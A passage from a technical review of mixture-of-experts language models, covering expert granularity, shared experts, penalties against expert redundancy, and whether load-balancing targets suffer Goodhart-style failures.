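Raising s lowered the loss at every model size, up to 128, the highest ratio tested. For a given s, the best granularity depended mainly on the number of active parameters. It was between 1/4 and 1/2 at 50 million, between 1/8 and 1/4 at 110 million, and 1/8 or less at 300 million. A developer with spare memory should therefore add experts and keep their size nearly the same.

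This fits the DeepSeekMoE results fairly well. DeepSeekMoE's main test model had 0.24 billion active expert parameters, divided among eight active experts. Li, Rothermel and colleagues recommend a granularity of around 1/4 for models like theirs, but the trend in their results suggests that larger models would do better with finer experts.

Making experts smaller did not help by itself. In models that divided a dense block into two, four or eight pieces and ran all of them on every token, the loss rose with the number of pieces. With equal weights, the pieces together can compute the same functions as the undivided block, so the difference must come from how the model trains. Small experts seem to be useful only when the router can choose among many of them.

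### Adding an expert that is always active

Li, Rothermel and colleagues also gave part of the active computation to a shared expert with 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of the dense block's width. In layers whose routed experts were all the same size, the loss with a shared expert was the same or slightly worse in every configuration. They write in the introduction that shared experts "consistently hurt", which is too strong because some of the losses were equal. The differences may still be real, because repeating training with five random seeds hardly changed the loss.

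Other studies disagree about whether shared experts help. The OLMoE paper also found that a shared expert made its model worse, though it tested only one model size. Two scaling studies from 2025, by Tian et al. and Zhao et al., favour shared experts, and Zhao et al. consider them essential. Li, Rothermel et al. suspect that these recommendations come from testing too narrow a range of configurations, but they didn't rerun either study to check.

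The balancing experiments paired balance-loss coefficients of 0.01 and 0.0001 with offset steps of 0 (no offsets) and 0.001. No combination was clearly best with up to 128 experts, but offsets did harm in layers with many more, probably because the step was too large. With 1,024 experts, the average routing probability is about 0.001, so one correction can be as large as the score it adjusts. The weaker coefficient without offsets also did badly, apparently because it left the load too uneven.

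These models are small by current standards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates about 160 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Each model also trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, or at most 6 billion tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. A shared expert might become more or less useful over a much longer training run.

### Random routing with and without shared experts

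Dai and colleagues argued that a shared expert makes the routed experts less redundant, but comparing losses can't test that. In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models that allow a more direct test. One model has 64 routed and two shared experts, while its counterpart has 66 routed experts of the same size and no shared ones. Both have about 498 million parameters and use eight experts per token, including any shared ones.

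If shared experts take over common knowledge, as Dai and colleagues argue, the routed experts should differ more from one another, and sending a token to the wrong ones should do more harm. Li, Ma and colleagues replaced the learned router with a uniformly random choice of experts, one layer at a time, and measured the relative rise in perplexity. In the early and middle layers, perplexity rose much less in the model with shared experts, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

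That doesn't show that the routed experts had become more alike, because they may simply have had less influence on the output. Disabling one shared expert raised perplexity far more than disabling one routed expert did, at all three checkpoints tested (20%, 50% and 100% of training). Li, Ma and colleagues also measured how much the layer's output could change if the router chose differently:

$$\text{expert variance} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{e=1}^{R}\frac{\|y_e-y\|^2}{\|y\|^2}$$

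Here R is the number of routed experts, y is the layer's actual output, and $y_e$ is its output if e were the only active routed expert. Both outputs include the shared experts. The variance was lower in every layer of the model with shared experts.

But this measure falls when a layer gains a large shared output, even if the routed experts stay the same. Suppose two routed experts produce (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the router picks the first. Without a shared expert, the variance is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. With a shared output of (10, 0), the actual output becomes (11, 0), the alternative becomes (10, 1), and the variance drops to (0 + 2/121)/2, or about 0.008. The routed experts differ as much as before, but the choice between them now hardly affects the total output.

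The shared experts may dominate partly because of the weighting rule, which, as in DeepSeekMoE, scales down only the routed outputs by their softmax probabilities. When the router gives 64 experts nearly equal probabilities, the six it selects have a combined weight of only about 6/64, or 0.09. Routed experts can compensate by producing larger outputs, but they start at a disadvantage. The effect may be weaker in models that rescale the selected weights, such as DeepSeek-V3.

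Without shared experts, the harm from random routing grew steadily across training checkpoints, as one would expect if the experts were becoming more specialized. With shared experts, it barely grew between 20% and 50% of training. Li, Ma and colleagues interpret this as slower specialization in routing. The result is good evidence that the model was slower to depend on its router, but the routed experts could have grown more different from one another at the usual pace while contributing little to the output.

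### Less benefit from activating more experts

Li, Ma and colleagues then trained models of four sizes with six, eight or ten active experts. The table shows how much perplexity fell between six active experts and ten. For scale, the last column gives the perplexity of the shared-expert model with eight active experts.

| Total parameters | Improvement without shared experts | Improvement with two shared experts | Perplexity with shared experts, eight active |
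|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.23 | 0.29 | 54.78 |
| 498 million | 1.32 | −0.03 | 28.31 |
| 625 million | 1.08 | 0.58 | 28.46 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.87 | −0.03 | 21.17 |

With six active experts, the models with shared experts predicted better than those without. The advantage shrank as the number of active experts rose, and in some cases disappeared. The benefit of a shared expert may therefore depend on how many routed experts are active with it, which could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

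Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the lost benefit to poor exploration. More active experts give the router many more combinations to try, while the shared experts make the results of different combinations hard to tell apart. A simpler explanation is that the extra experts are the ones the router ranks lowest, so they have small weights and add little to a large shared output. The experiments don't clearly distinguish between these explanations.

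The two models in each pair also differ in batch size, because the training software needed a different number of processors for 66 or 130 routed experts than for 64 or 128. This weakens direct comparisons between models with and without shared experts. It should matter less for the improvements in the table, each of which is measured between models of the same kind.

Their remedy, MirrorMoE, reduces the number of experts that have a real effect early in training:

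1. The router computes its usual probabilities, and a second set from the same scores with their signs reversed, which favours the experts it likes least.
2. It mixes the two sets and selects the experts with the highest mixed probabilities. The reversed set starts with 40% of the mixture, and its share falls to zero by the end of training.
3. The layer weights the selected experts' outputs by the usual probabilities alone, so an expert selected for its low score adds almost nothing.

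In the largest model, MirrorMoE lowered perplexity from 21.17 to 20.50 and raised the average score on six commonsense tests from 45.2 to 46.9. In the smallest model, it lowered perplexity from 54.78 to 51.77. Starting with fewer active experts and adding more over time lowered it only to 54.19. MirrorMoE made little difference to most models without shared experts, which supports the idea that it corrects a problem specific to shared experts.

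It also widens the gap between load and routing weight, because the balance loss still counts tokens sent to experts with low scores.

### When a common part needs its own expert

The analysis by He and colleagues helps to explain why shared experts have such inconsistent effects. In their example of a straight line plus waves, a routed expert that has to fit the line with K waves has an expected squared error of roughly

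$$\frac{a}{K} + \frac{bK}{n}$$

where n is now the number of training examples, and a and b are constants. More waves fit the slope better, which shrinks the first term, but each wave adds another quantity to estimate from noisy data, which increases the second. The best K grows like √n, which is why the error shrinks only slowly without a shared expert. With one to fit the line, the number of waves can stay fixed.

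He and colleagues also consider a case where the common part is the more complicated one. All regions share a complicated smooth function, and each adds a different constant. Routed experts that can fit only simple local functions would approximate the smooth function badly, so a shared expert suited to smooth functions again helps. In simulations of both cases, the version with a shared expert had lower error at every sample size shown.

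The ties in *Slicing and Dicing* are compatible with the analysis, which predicts an advantage only when the shared expert is better suited to the common part than the routed experts are.

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, found a clearer benefit from shared experts in a very different setting. He trained new layers to reproduce the output of one feed-forward block from Pythia-70M, a small dense language model. Each routed expert had a single hidden unit, and 256 units were active per token. The new layer left 2.97% of the variance in the block's output unexplained when all 256 units were routed, and 2.28% when 128 were shared and 128 routed, the lowest of the mixtures he tried.

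A layer with only routed units could match the mixed layer by selecting the same 128 units for every token. The mixed layer is therefore strictly less flexible, and Boix-Adsera suggests that it did better because it is easier to train. The result is evidence for shared experts, but it doesn't show that they made the routed experts less redundant. It also comes from training layers to copy a single, already trained block, not from training a language model.

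Shared experts could have a further advantage when a whole model is trained with a balance loss. The loss normally discourages routing every token to the same expert, but it doesn't apply to shared experts, so a shared expert might help by doing work that every token uses. However, the small models in *Slicing and Dicing* did just as well without one.

### What current models do

Developers have not settled on one design. DeepSeek still uses both small routed experts and shared experts, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Qwen3-235B has 128 experts per layer, uses eight per token and has no shared expert. According to Jiguo Li's survey of these architectures, it relies on global-batch balancing to let common abilities form among the routed experts. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that the later Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has one shared expert and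 uses eight of its 256 routed experts.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them. Each token uses two shared experts and 16 of the 896 routed experts. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the routed experts work on a compressed version of the token vector with 3,584 entries, while the shared experts receive all 7,168. With the same hidden width, each shared expert has twice as many weights as a routed one.

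K3's shared experts therefore differ from its routed experts in more than how often they run. The shared experts still have access to information that the compression removes, so they could be better suited to some common functions. K3 is closer than DeepSeekMoE to the conditions of He and colleagues' analysis, and tests on layers with uncompressed routed experts may not predict how much K3 gains.

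Developers may also keep shared experts for speed. Jiguo Li notes that processors can run them while token data travels to routed experts on other devices, and that DeepSeek-V2 did this. A shared expert could therefore be worth having even if it left the loss unchanged and the routed experts as redundant as before.

### What performance can show about specialization

Performance provides some evidence that experts differ. If all the experts in a layer computed the same function, adding more of them while keeping the number of active parameters fixed shouldn't improve the loss. In *Slicing and Dicing*, the loss kept improving up to the highest ratio of total to active parameters tested, so the additional experts can't all have been copies of the others.

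The loss doesn't show how much the experts overlap or how they divide the work. DeepSeek's results with hash routing suggest that even an arbitrary but consistent division can account for much of the benefit. A change in design can also improve the loss by making training easier, as in Boix-Adsera's experiment. To attribute an improvement to specialization, researchers would need to compare matched models and show that the harm from removing or swapping experts is more specific in the model with the lower loss. Li, Ma and colleagues' random-routing test is a step in this direction, but it measures overall perplexity, not which abilities suffer.

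Loss can also miss differences in model quality. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen Team reports that one change to how layers read and write their shared state barely lowered the loss but clearly improved benchmark scores. Another change, enlarging a table of word sequences, kept lowering the loss after benchmark scores had stopped rising. Neither change involved shared experts, but models with and without a shared expert could likewise have equal losses and still differ in factual recall or reasoning.

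## Training objectives that penalize redundancy directly

Balancing the load doesn't stop experts from duplicating one another, so some researchers add a penalty for similarity between experts. Some penalties compare the experts' outputs, while others compare the router's vectors or the sets of tokens that the experts receive. Each penalty is useful only if it is high whenever experts do much the same work.

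### Different outputs for the same token

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that the balance loss sends experts tokens that don't suit them. The experts then become more alike, which gives the router less to choose between. Guo and colleagues keep the balance loss and add two terms. The first, an orthogonality loss, applies to experts that process the same token. It penalizes the projection of one expert's output onto another's, which has length

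$$\|E_i(x)\|\,|\cos\theta_{ij}(x)|$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two outputs. If the outputs are (2, 2) and (3, 0), the angle is 45 degrees and the projection of the first onto the second has length 2. For outputs at right angles, the length is 0.

The second term, a variance loss, rewards routing weights that change from token to token. If $s_{t,i}$ is expert i's routing weight on token t (0 if the router doesn't select it) and $\bar s_i$ is the expert's average weight, then

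$$L_v = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\left(s_{t,i}-\bar s_i\right)^2$$

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models with these terms and with four existing balancing methods, then tested them on 11 benchmarks. Their method had the best score in 29 of the 33 comparisons. Compared with the ordinary balance loss, it raised scores on GSM8K, a grade-school maths test, from 15.7% to 35.0% for DeepSeekMoE-16B, from 44.8% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and from 82.3% to 87.6% for Moonlight-16B. The new terms hardly changed how evenly the load was spread. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MaxVio settled at 2.48 with the balance loss, whether or not the new terms were present, and at 6.14 without it.

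The study also reports up to 45% less overlap between experts and over 150% more variance in routing scores. The two terms optimize for nearly the same quantities, so these figures mainly confirm that the optimization worked. The benchmark scores are independent evidence, but they all come from fine-tuning. Every MMLU score is between 27% and 41%, and guessing would give 25%, so the fine-tuning may have damaged the models' general knowledge. Removing the balance loss without adding the two terms also gave better results than using the balance loss alone, so the terms are not the only way to improve on that baseline.

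A router can satisfy both terms without useful specialization. In the example of eight tokens and four experts, a confident router gives each expert a weight of 1 on two tokens and 0 on the other six, whether it separates code from prose or mixes them. The variance loss is therefore the same for both routings, and a fixed hash would do equally well.

The orthogonality loss falls if the outputs shrink. For example, replacing an output of (2, 2) with (1, 1) halves the projection but leaves the angle unchanged. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) criticizes another orthogonality loss because outputs of zero would minimize it, and rescales the outputs before comparing them.

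Experts can also produce orthogonal outputs without specializing. Two random vectors with 2,048 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so experts' outputs can be nearly orthogonal before any training. If one expert outputs (a, 0) and another outputs (0, a), where a is the same function of the token, their outputs are always orthogonal, even though both experts compute the same thing and write it to different coordinates.

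### Different weights, similar functions

Penalizing similar weights takes less compute, because it doesn't require running any experts. *Geometric Regularization in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tests a penalty on the squared similarity between experts' weight matrices. The penalty was meant to reduce the overlap between weights but increased it by up to 114%. Prediction loss fell by 0.9% on Wikipedia text, rose by 0.9% on simple stories, and varied widely between runs on a third dataset.

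The outputs of experts active on the same token overlapped about 1,000 times as much as expert weights did. Across seven measurements, output overlap and weight overlap were not significantly correlated (r = −0.29). Seven measurements are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the difference in size shows that experts with nearly unrelated weights can produce clearly related outputs.

Molodtsov and colleagues found the same gap in larger models. They compared an ordinary model of OLMoE's design with one trained using their method, which rewards the router for concentrating each token's probability on few experts. The average cosine similarity between experts' weights was 0.012 in the first model and 0.013 in the second. By that measure alone, the experts in both models would look almost perfectly distinct, but a measure based on their representations gave 0.609 and 0.584.

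The method also lowered perplexity in 10 of 11 text domains, for example from 39.9 to 37.3 on general web text. Training didn't target the similarity measure directly, so both results are independent of the penalty. But lower redundancy may not be what improved prediction, because similarity fell only slightly compared with its spread (0.158 and 0.105 in the two models), and the method also forces each token to use two experts from each of four groups.

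### Right angles in the router

Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, replace the balance loss with a penalty on the router. Let R be the router's matrix, with one column per expert, and I the identity matrix. The penalty, called SimBal, is

$$L_{\text{SimBal}} = \|R^{\top}R - I\|_1$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of $R^{\top}R$ and I. It is 0 when every expert's router vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Omi and colleagues reason that such a router preserves the angles between tokens, so similar tokens consistently go to the same experts and fewer experts have to learn the same things.

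That argument holds fully only for a square matrix. Their larger model has 32 experts and token vectors with 1,536 entries, so the router's scores depend on only 32 of the 1,536 directions. Suppose that token vectors have three entries and the router vectors of two experts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The penalty is 0. The tokens (10, 1, 5) and (10, 1, −5) differ only in the third entry, which doesn't affect the scores, so both go to the first expert. If all tokens start with 10 and 1, the layer has collapsed, but the penalty is still 0 because its formula doesn't include any tokens.

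This didn't happen in the experiments, which used 32 experts per layer, four of them active. With SimBal, perplexity fell from 14.09 to 13.69 in a model with 627 million parameters and from 8.52 to 8.30 in one with 3.1 billion. SimBal needed about 36% fewer training tokens to match the final result of the balance loss.

Omi and colleagues tracked redundancy by passing tokens through all the experts in a layer, including those the router hadn't selected, and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs. With the balance loss, similarity rose mostly early in training but kept growing for much of the run. With SimBal, it stayed low and almost constant.

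This is a fairer test than measuring the router's angles, because SimBal doesn't train the outputs directly. But the average similarities were tiny under both methods. In the least redundant layer of the larger model, the average was 0.024 with the balance loss and 0.003 with SimBal, or angles of 88.6 and 89.8 degrees. A difference this small seems unlikely to explain a 2.5% drop in perplexity. Positive and negative similarities can also cancel out in the average. Disabling experts would have been a more direct test, but Omi and colleagues decided against it because they considered it too coarse and thought it required too much computation.

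An appendix to their paper suggests a simpler reason for the improvement. The table shows results for the smaller model with softmax scores. Its last column gives the average share of a layer's experts that receive at least one token in a sequence.

| Balancing method | Perplexity | Experts used per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Balance loss | 14.09 | 100% |
| SimBal | 13.69 | 100% |
| Offsets | 13.71 | 51% |
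| Offsets and SimBal | 13.70 | 76% |
| Offsets and balance loss | 14.15 | 99.7% |

Both models with the balance loss had a perplexity of about 14.1, and the three without it had about 13.7. With sigmoid scores, offsets alone reached 13.62, better than SimBal. Most of SimBal's advantage may therefore come from leaving out the balance loss, which apparently counted load on each device separately. Widening the loss's balancing window might have closed much of the gap.

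A separate experiment fits this explanation. In *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025) added a router orthogonality penalty to a model while keeping the balance loss, and saw only limited gains. Their router vectors were already nearly orthogonal without the penalty, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.15.

### Spreading selections over pairs of experts

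The router-similarity loss of Yuan and colleagues targets a problem that the balance loss misses, experts that always work in the same pairs. For experts i and j, let $W_{ij}$ be the number of tokens that use both, divided by the average for all pairs. The loss is

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,i}\,p_{t,j}$$

where T is the number of tokens. When i and j are the same expert, $W_{ii}$ is the expert's load divided by the average load, so these terms work much like a balance loss. The other terms push down the probabilities of pairs that the router selects too often.

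With four experts, two active per token and a probability of 0.5 each, the loss is 2 if the experts always work in the same two pairs and 1 if the router uses all six pairs equally. The balance loss is 1 in both cases.

Yuan and colleagues measured a wider spread of pairs with their loss, but the loss trains for something close to that. Image quality, a separate measure, also improved. The Fréchet inception distance fell to 10.77, lower than with the balance loss or without any balancing. Load was also more even, with a MaxVio of 0.85 against 2.05 for the balance loss.

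Like the balance loss, the new loss cannot detect uneven routing when all scores are identical. Yuan and colleagues calculate that it equals 1 in this case, which they call random assignment. But the weights $W_{ij}$ always add up to N², so the loss is 1 however the router breaks the ties, even if it sends every token to the same few experts.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Function Over Form*, use a related idea that they call distributional orthogonalization. They write each expert's selections as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per token. The distance $d_{ij}$ between two experts is the number of tokens that go to one but not the other. With k of N experts active on each of m tokens, the distances over all ordered pairs always add up to 2mk(N − k). The loss is based on the sum of their squares,

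$$L = \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}^{\,2}$$

which is smallest when all the distances are equal. Training uses a smooth approximation because selections are all-or-nothing.

In the eight-token example with one active expert per token, balanced routing puts every pair of experts at a distance of 4, and the sum is 12 × 16 = 192. If expert 1 receives every token, its distance from each of the others is 8, while the others are at distance 0 from one another. The sum doubles to 6 × 64 = 384. The loss therefore penalizes collapse without a separate balance loss. But it doesn't distinguish sorted from mixed routing, since both give 192. With only one active expert per token, no two experts share a token, so $d_{ij}$ is the sum of their loads and the method is another way of balancing load.

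With more active experts, the distance also depends on how many tokens the two experts share:

$$d_{ij} = n_i + n_j - 2c_{ij}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens that expert i receives and $c_{ij}$ is the number that experts i and j share. In the ideal case, all experts have equal loads and every pair shares the same number of tokens. Each token routed to k experts adds k(k − 1) to the total of the $c_{ij}$ over ordered pairs, whichever experts the router chooses, so the loss can't change the average overlap and can only spread it more evenly. He, Liu and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they describe the ideal case as the smallest possible overlap and infer that each expert develops a specialized role.

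A router that chose experts at random would also spread it evenly. The loss would even penalize some useful specialization, because it would penalize a router for always using the same experts together. In Falke and colleagues' testbed, the best router reserved four experts for each language and always used those four together on text specific to that language.

### Tying each router vector to its expert

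A router chooses experts without ever seeing their weights. Lv and colleagues argue that it therefore has only a rough idea of what each expert can do. Their remedy, expert-router coupling, treats each expert's router vector as a stand-in for the tokens it receives:

1. Take the router vector of each expert i and multiply its entries by random numbers close to 1. The noise is small enough to keep the vector closer to its original than to any other router vector.
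2. Feed it through the first weight matrix of every expert j, and record the size of the response, $M_{ij}$.
3. Penalize expert i if another expert responds too strongly to its vector, or if it responds too strongly to another expert's vector:

$$L = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\max(M_{ij}-\alpha M_{ii},\,0)+\max(M_{ji}-\alpha M_{ii},\,0)\Big]$$

The setting α controls how strict the penalty is. If an expert's response to its own vector is 4, then α = 1 allows the other responses to be as high as 4, and α = 0.5 allows only 2. The calculation covers N² responses regardless of how many tokens are in the batch, and it slowed training by less than 1%.

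Lv and colleagues tested the penalty in models with 3 billion and 15 billion parameters, keeping the ordinary balance loss. The penalty raised the smaller model's average accuracy over ten benchmarks and left its load almost unchanged. In the larger model, which has 256 experts, it raised MMLU from 63.5 to 64.6, TriviaQA (factual recall) from 47.2 to 49.1 and GSM8K from 45.2 to 45.8. These gains are modest, but they come from training models from scratch, and the penalty doesn't directly target any of these scores.

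The evidence that the experts became more specialized is less independent, because it comes from the same weights and router vectors that the penalty acts on. Lv and colleagues show that the experts' weights form clearer clusters, and that the distance between router vectors grows as α falls.

Lv and colleagues checked whether the model was lowering the penalty merely by making some vectors or matrices larger. Scaling up one router vector reduces some terms of the loss but increases others, and the sizes in the trained model were similar to those in the baseline. In an ablation without the noise, most of the benefit disappeared. They conclude that the experts had taken another shortcut, adapting to the exact router vectors and not to the tokens around them.

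Even with the noise, the experts could avoid the penalty while remaining almost identical. Each expert in the smaller model has 768 hidden units, and the penalty could be 0 if one unit responded strongly to the expert's own router vector and the other 767 were the same in every expert. The better benchmark scores make it unlikely that the experts differed only in this way, but a low penalty can't rule it out.

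The experiments with α also give a reason not to maximize specialization. With 64 experts, α = 1 worked best and stricter settings reduced the gains. With 256 experts, the best value was 0.5. Lv and colleagues suggest that a layer with few experts needs more generalists, because the router must be able to find a good combination of experts for any token.

### Even load and dissimilar experts can come apart

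He, Liu and colleagues compared several balancing methods using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of whether two networks respond to the same inputs in similar ways. They passed a fixed set of tokens through every expert, ignoring the router, and recorded the values of each expert's hidden units in a table $A_i$ with one row per token. After subtracting the mean of each column to get $\tilde A_i$, they computed

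$$\text{CKA}(i,j) = \sqrt{\frac{\|\tilde A_i^{\top}\tilde A_j\|_F^2}{\|\tilde A_i^{\top}\tilde A_i\|_F\;\|\tilde A_j^{\top}\tilde A_j\|_F}}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each expert had a single hidden unit, this would be the size of the correlation between the two units. Values of 1, 2 and 3 on three tokens compared with 2, 4 and 6 give a CKA of 1, and compared with 3, 0 and 3 they give 0.

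For larger experts, centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which tokens produce similar responses in each expert. Rescaling or rotating an expert's responses doesn't change the score, and neither does reordering its hidden units. The two experts that produce (a, 0) and (0, a) would therefore have a CKA of 1, even though an orthogonality loss scores them as completely different.

The comparison used a model with 4.8 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, eight of them active, trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the average CKA over all pairs of experts in two layers. The router orthogonality method penalizes router vectors for pointing in similar directions and has no separate balance loss.

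| Method | CKA, layer 4 | CKA, layer 8 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets | 0.263 | 0.115 | 8.462 |
| Balance loss, global batch | 0.089 | 0.077 | 8.460 |
| Router orthogonality | 0.084 | 0.084 | 8.466 |
| Distributional loss | 0.086 | 0.071 | 8.443 |

Offsets spread tokens almost evenly across experts but produced the most similar experts. Router orthogonality produced some of the least similar experts but sent far more tokens to a few experts than to the rest. So neither even load nor dissimilar experts guarantees the other. The result for offsets also goes against the view that offsets leave experts most free to specialize.

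The same skew could occur in SimBal, which relies on an orthogonal router too. It also fixes the length of each router vector, which may help prevent imbalance. But Omi and colleagues checked only whether experts received any tokens, and a badly skewed layer could pass that test.

Even the experts trained with offsets were far from duplicates. He, Liu and colleagues added the square root to make the differences easier to see. In the standard definition of CKA, which omits it, 0.263 becomes about 0.07 and 0.089 becomes about 0.01. Low similarity isn't always a good sign, because CKA includes tokens that an expert would never receive. When the load is badly skewed, some experts may differ from the others mainly because they had little training.

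The distributional loss was not designed to minimize CKA, so the low CKA between experts trained with it is independent evidence that they differ. But a balance loss over the global batch produced CKA nearly as low in both layers, so most of the reduction in similarity does not require a new objective.

Perplexity hardly tracked how similar the experts were. Router orthogonality had the worst perplexity in the table despite its dissimilar experts, while offsets nearly tied with the global balance loss even though their experts were much more similar. The distributional loss had the best perplexity, but only by 0.2% over the global balance loss. Its lead was about the same in a 30-billion-parameter model (6.086 against 6.099), where it also scored best on all six benchmarks. This consistency is encouraging, though each figure appears to come from a single run.

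The distributional loss left the load noticeably uneven, and on one type of processor this made training about 7% slower than with offsets. He, Liu and colleagues recovered most of the lost speed by copying busy experts to less busy devices, which doesn't change what the model learns. They argue that the training objective should deal only with how experts divide the tokens, and that the software that runs the hardware should handle uneven load.

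## Whether the balance target is gamed like other proxies

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a statistical relationship to break down once people use it for control. If a school is judged by its test scores, for example, the scores may rise without the pupils learning more. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) also explains:

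- **Regressional:** the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for the proxy partly selects for the difference between them. A basketball team chosen by height alone will include some tall but mediocre players.
- **Extremal:** strong optimization leads into a range where the relationship no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
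- **Adversarial:** an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Researchers don't appear to have applied these categories to expert balancing, so the matches suggested below are inferences from the experiments, not published results.

### What balance was meant to secure

Whether a proxy has failed depends on what it was meant to achieve. Developers balance load to keep hardware busy and to prevent collapse. If even load achieves both, the target hasn't been gamed when experts fail to specialize, because specialization is a separate goal that load doesn't measure.

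An even load clearly helps the hardware, but the evidence that it improves the model is more mixed. Shazeer and colleagues tried several strengths for their two balancing penalties. Models trained with at least one penalty had similar quality, and the model trained with neither was much worse. *OLMoE* also reports lower training and validation loss with a balance loss than without one. The paper still favors eventually removing the balance loss, because it forces the model to use all experts about equally.

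Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, found that balancing barely improved prediction. They trained models with 2.25 billion parameters on about 1.1 billion tokens, switching from books to program code halfway through. With 64 experts per layer and no balancing, 45% of experts received less than a quarter of their fair share of tokens, and 16% received practically none. Yet perplexity was 3.30, compared with 3.29 with a balance loss and 3.31 with offsets. The unbalanced result comes from a single short run, and idle experts may hurt prediction more when there is enough training data to make use of them.

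The two purposes can also conflict. Li points out that a model may need its experts to specialize unevenly, while the hardware works best with an even load.

### Three ways even load can mislead

A layer can meet the target while its experts remain largely interchangeable. If the developer takes even load as a sign of specialization, this best fits the causal form of Goodhart's law. If the developer only wanted busy hardware, it isn't a Goodhart effect. Experts that have divided up varied text may well have fairly even loads, but evening out the loads doesn't make experts divide up the text. In the previous section's comparison of expert similarity, offsets produced nearly even load and the most similar experts.

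Experts can also receive equal numbers of tokens but influence the output unequally. An offset raises an expert's token count without raising its routing weight, which again resembles the causal form.

Counts can even be a poor measure of hardware use if they cover too long a period. Hou and Yurtsever tested an offset rule whose steps are proportional to each expert's shortfall. At its strongest settings, nearly every token in a batch selected the same expert, so MaxVio reached its ceiling of 7. But the overloaded expert kept changing, so every expert averaged at least a quarter of its fair share over 2,000 steps, even though the hardware was badly unbalanced at each step. This fits the extremal form, because the long-run average is a reasonable guide to hardware balance at moderate settings but not at extreme ones.

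Balancing load over a narrow window causes a different problem by discouraging experts from specializing by subject. For hardware, balance within each small batch is a real goal, so the harm to specialization is a conflict between goals. If the purpose is only to train every expert, balance within each batch is stricter than necessary. The extremal form of Goodhart's law is the closest match, but a poor one, because the relationship between target and goal breaks down from a lack of variety in the batch, not from strong optimization.

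Hou and Yurtsever's experiments on the released OLMoE model show how much the variety of text matters. They continued training the model either on a mixture of six kinds of text or on code alone, where even a whole batch contains only one subject. They then measured the mutual information between subject and expert on seven kinds of text, where the highest possible value is 1.95 nats.

| Balancing | MaxVio after mixed text | Mutual information after mixed text | MaxVio after code | Mutual information after code |
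|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.146 | 5.79 | 0.137 |
| Balance loss | 0.88 | 0.135 | 4.29 | 0.110 |
| Offsets | 0.34 | 0.145 | 0.46 | 0.074 |
| Offsets, set to zero after training | 0.87 | 0.147 | 4.14 | 0.110 |

On mixed text, offsets made the load much more even while barely reducing routing specialization. On code, they cut the mutual information to about half of what it was without balancing. Setting the offsets to zero after training on code restored more than half of the lost mutual information. It also lowered perplexity on code from 2.19 to 2.17, so the model predicted code slightly better with the router's unadjusted choices, but the load became very uneven again.

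### Gaming without intent

A router has no intentions, which is one objection to calling any of this gaming. Gradient descent only adjusts its weights to lower the total loss. This rules out the adversarial form, but the other three forms require only that something be selected for its score.

A well-known example is the reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares this proxy score with a separate "gold" score that stands in for real quality. As optimization continues, the gold score rises and then falls. The paper doesn't attribute the fall to deliberate manipulation, because the models weren't capable of it.

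The closest equivalent in expert balancing is a training run by Tao and colleagues in which the balance loss fell while the load became less even. If this happened because the busy experts were chosen by narrow margins, it was extremal Goodhart, because the balance loss normally rises with imbalance but this run had reached a range where it didn't. The balance loss failed to measure load in this run, which is a separate issue from whether load measures specialization.

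### Does more balancing eventually do harm?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines when pushing a proxy does actual harm. It models the proxy M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

$$M = G + \xi$$

If the error in the proxy M is normally distributed, selecting for high M gradually stops being useful. But if very large errors are common enough, as in a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than that of the goal G, the highest values of M come mostly from error, and among them G is negatively correlated with M.

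This doesn't apply directly to expert load, which has a best possible value. Once every expert receives the same number of tokens, the balance score can't improve any further. Raising the coefficient of the balance loss can still do harm, though, because it gives balance more weight relative to prediction. Hou and Yurtsever varied the coefficient while continuing OLMoE's training on code.

| Coefficient | MaxVio | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier mixture | MMLU |
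|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.83 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.08 | 2.30 | 2.22 | 7.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 7.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 2.29 | 8.38 | 0.41 |

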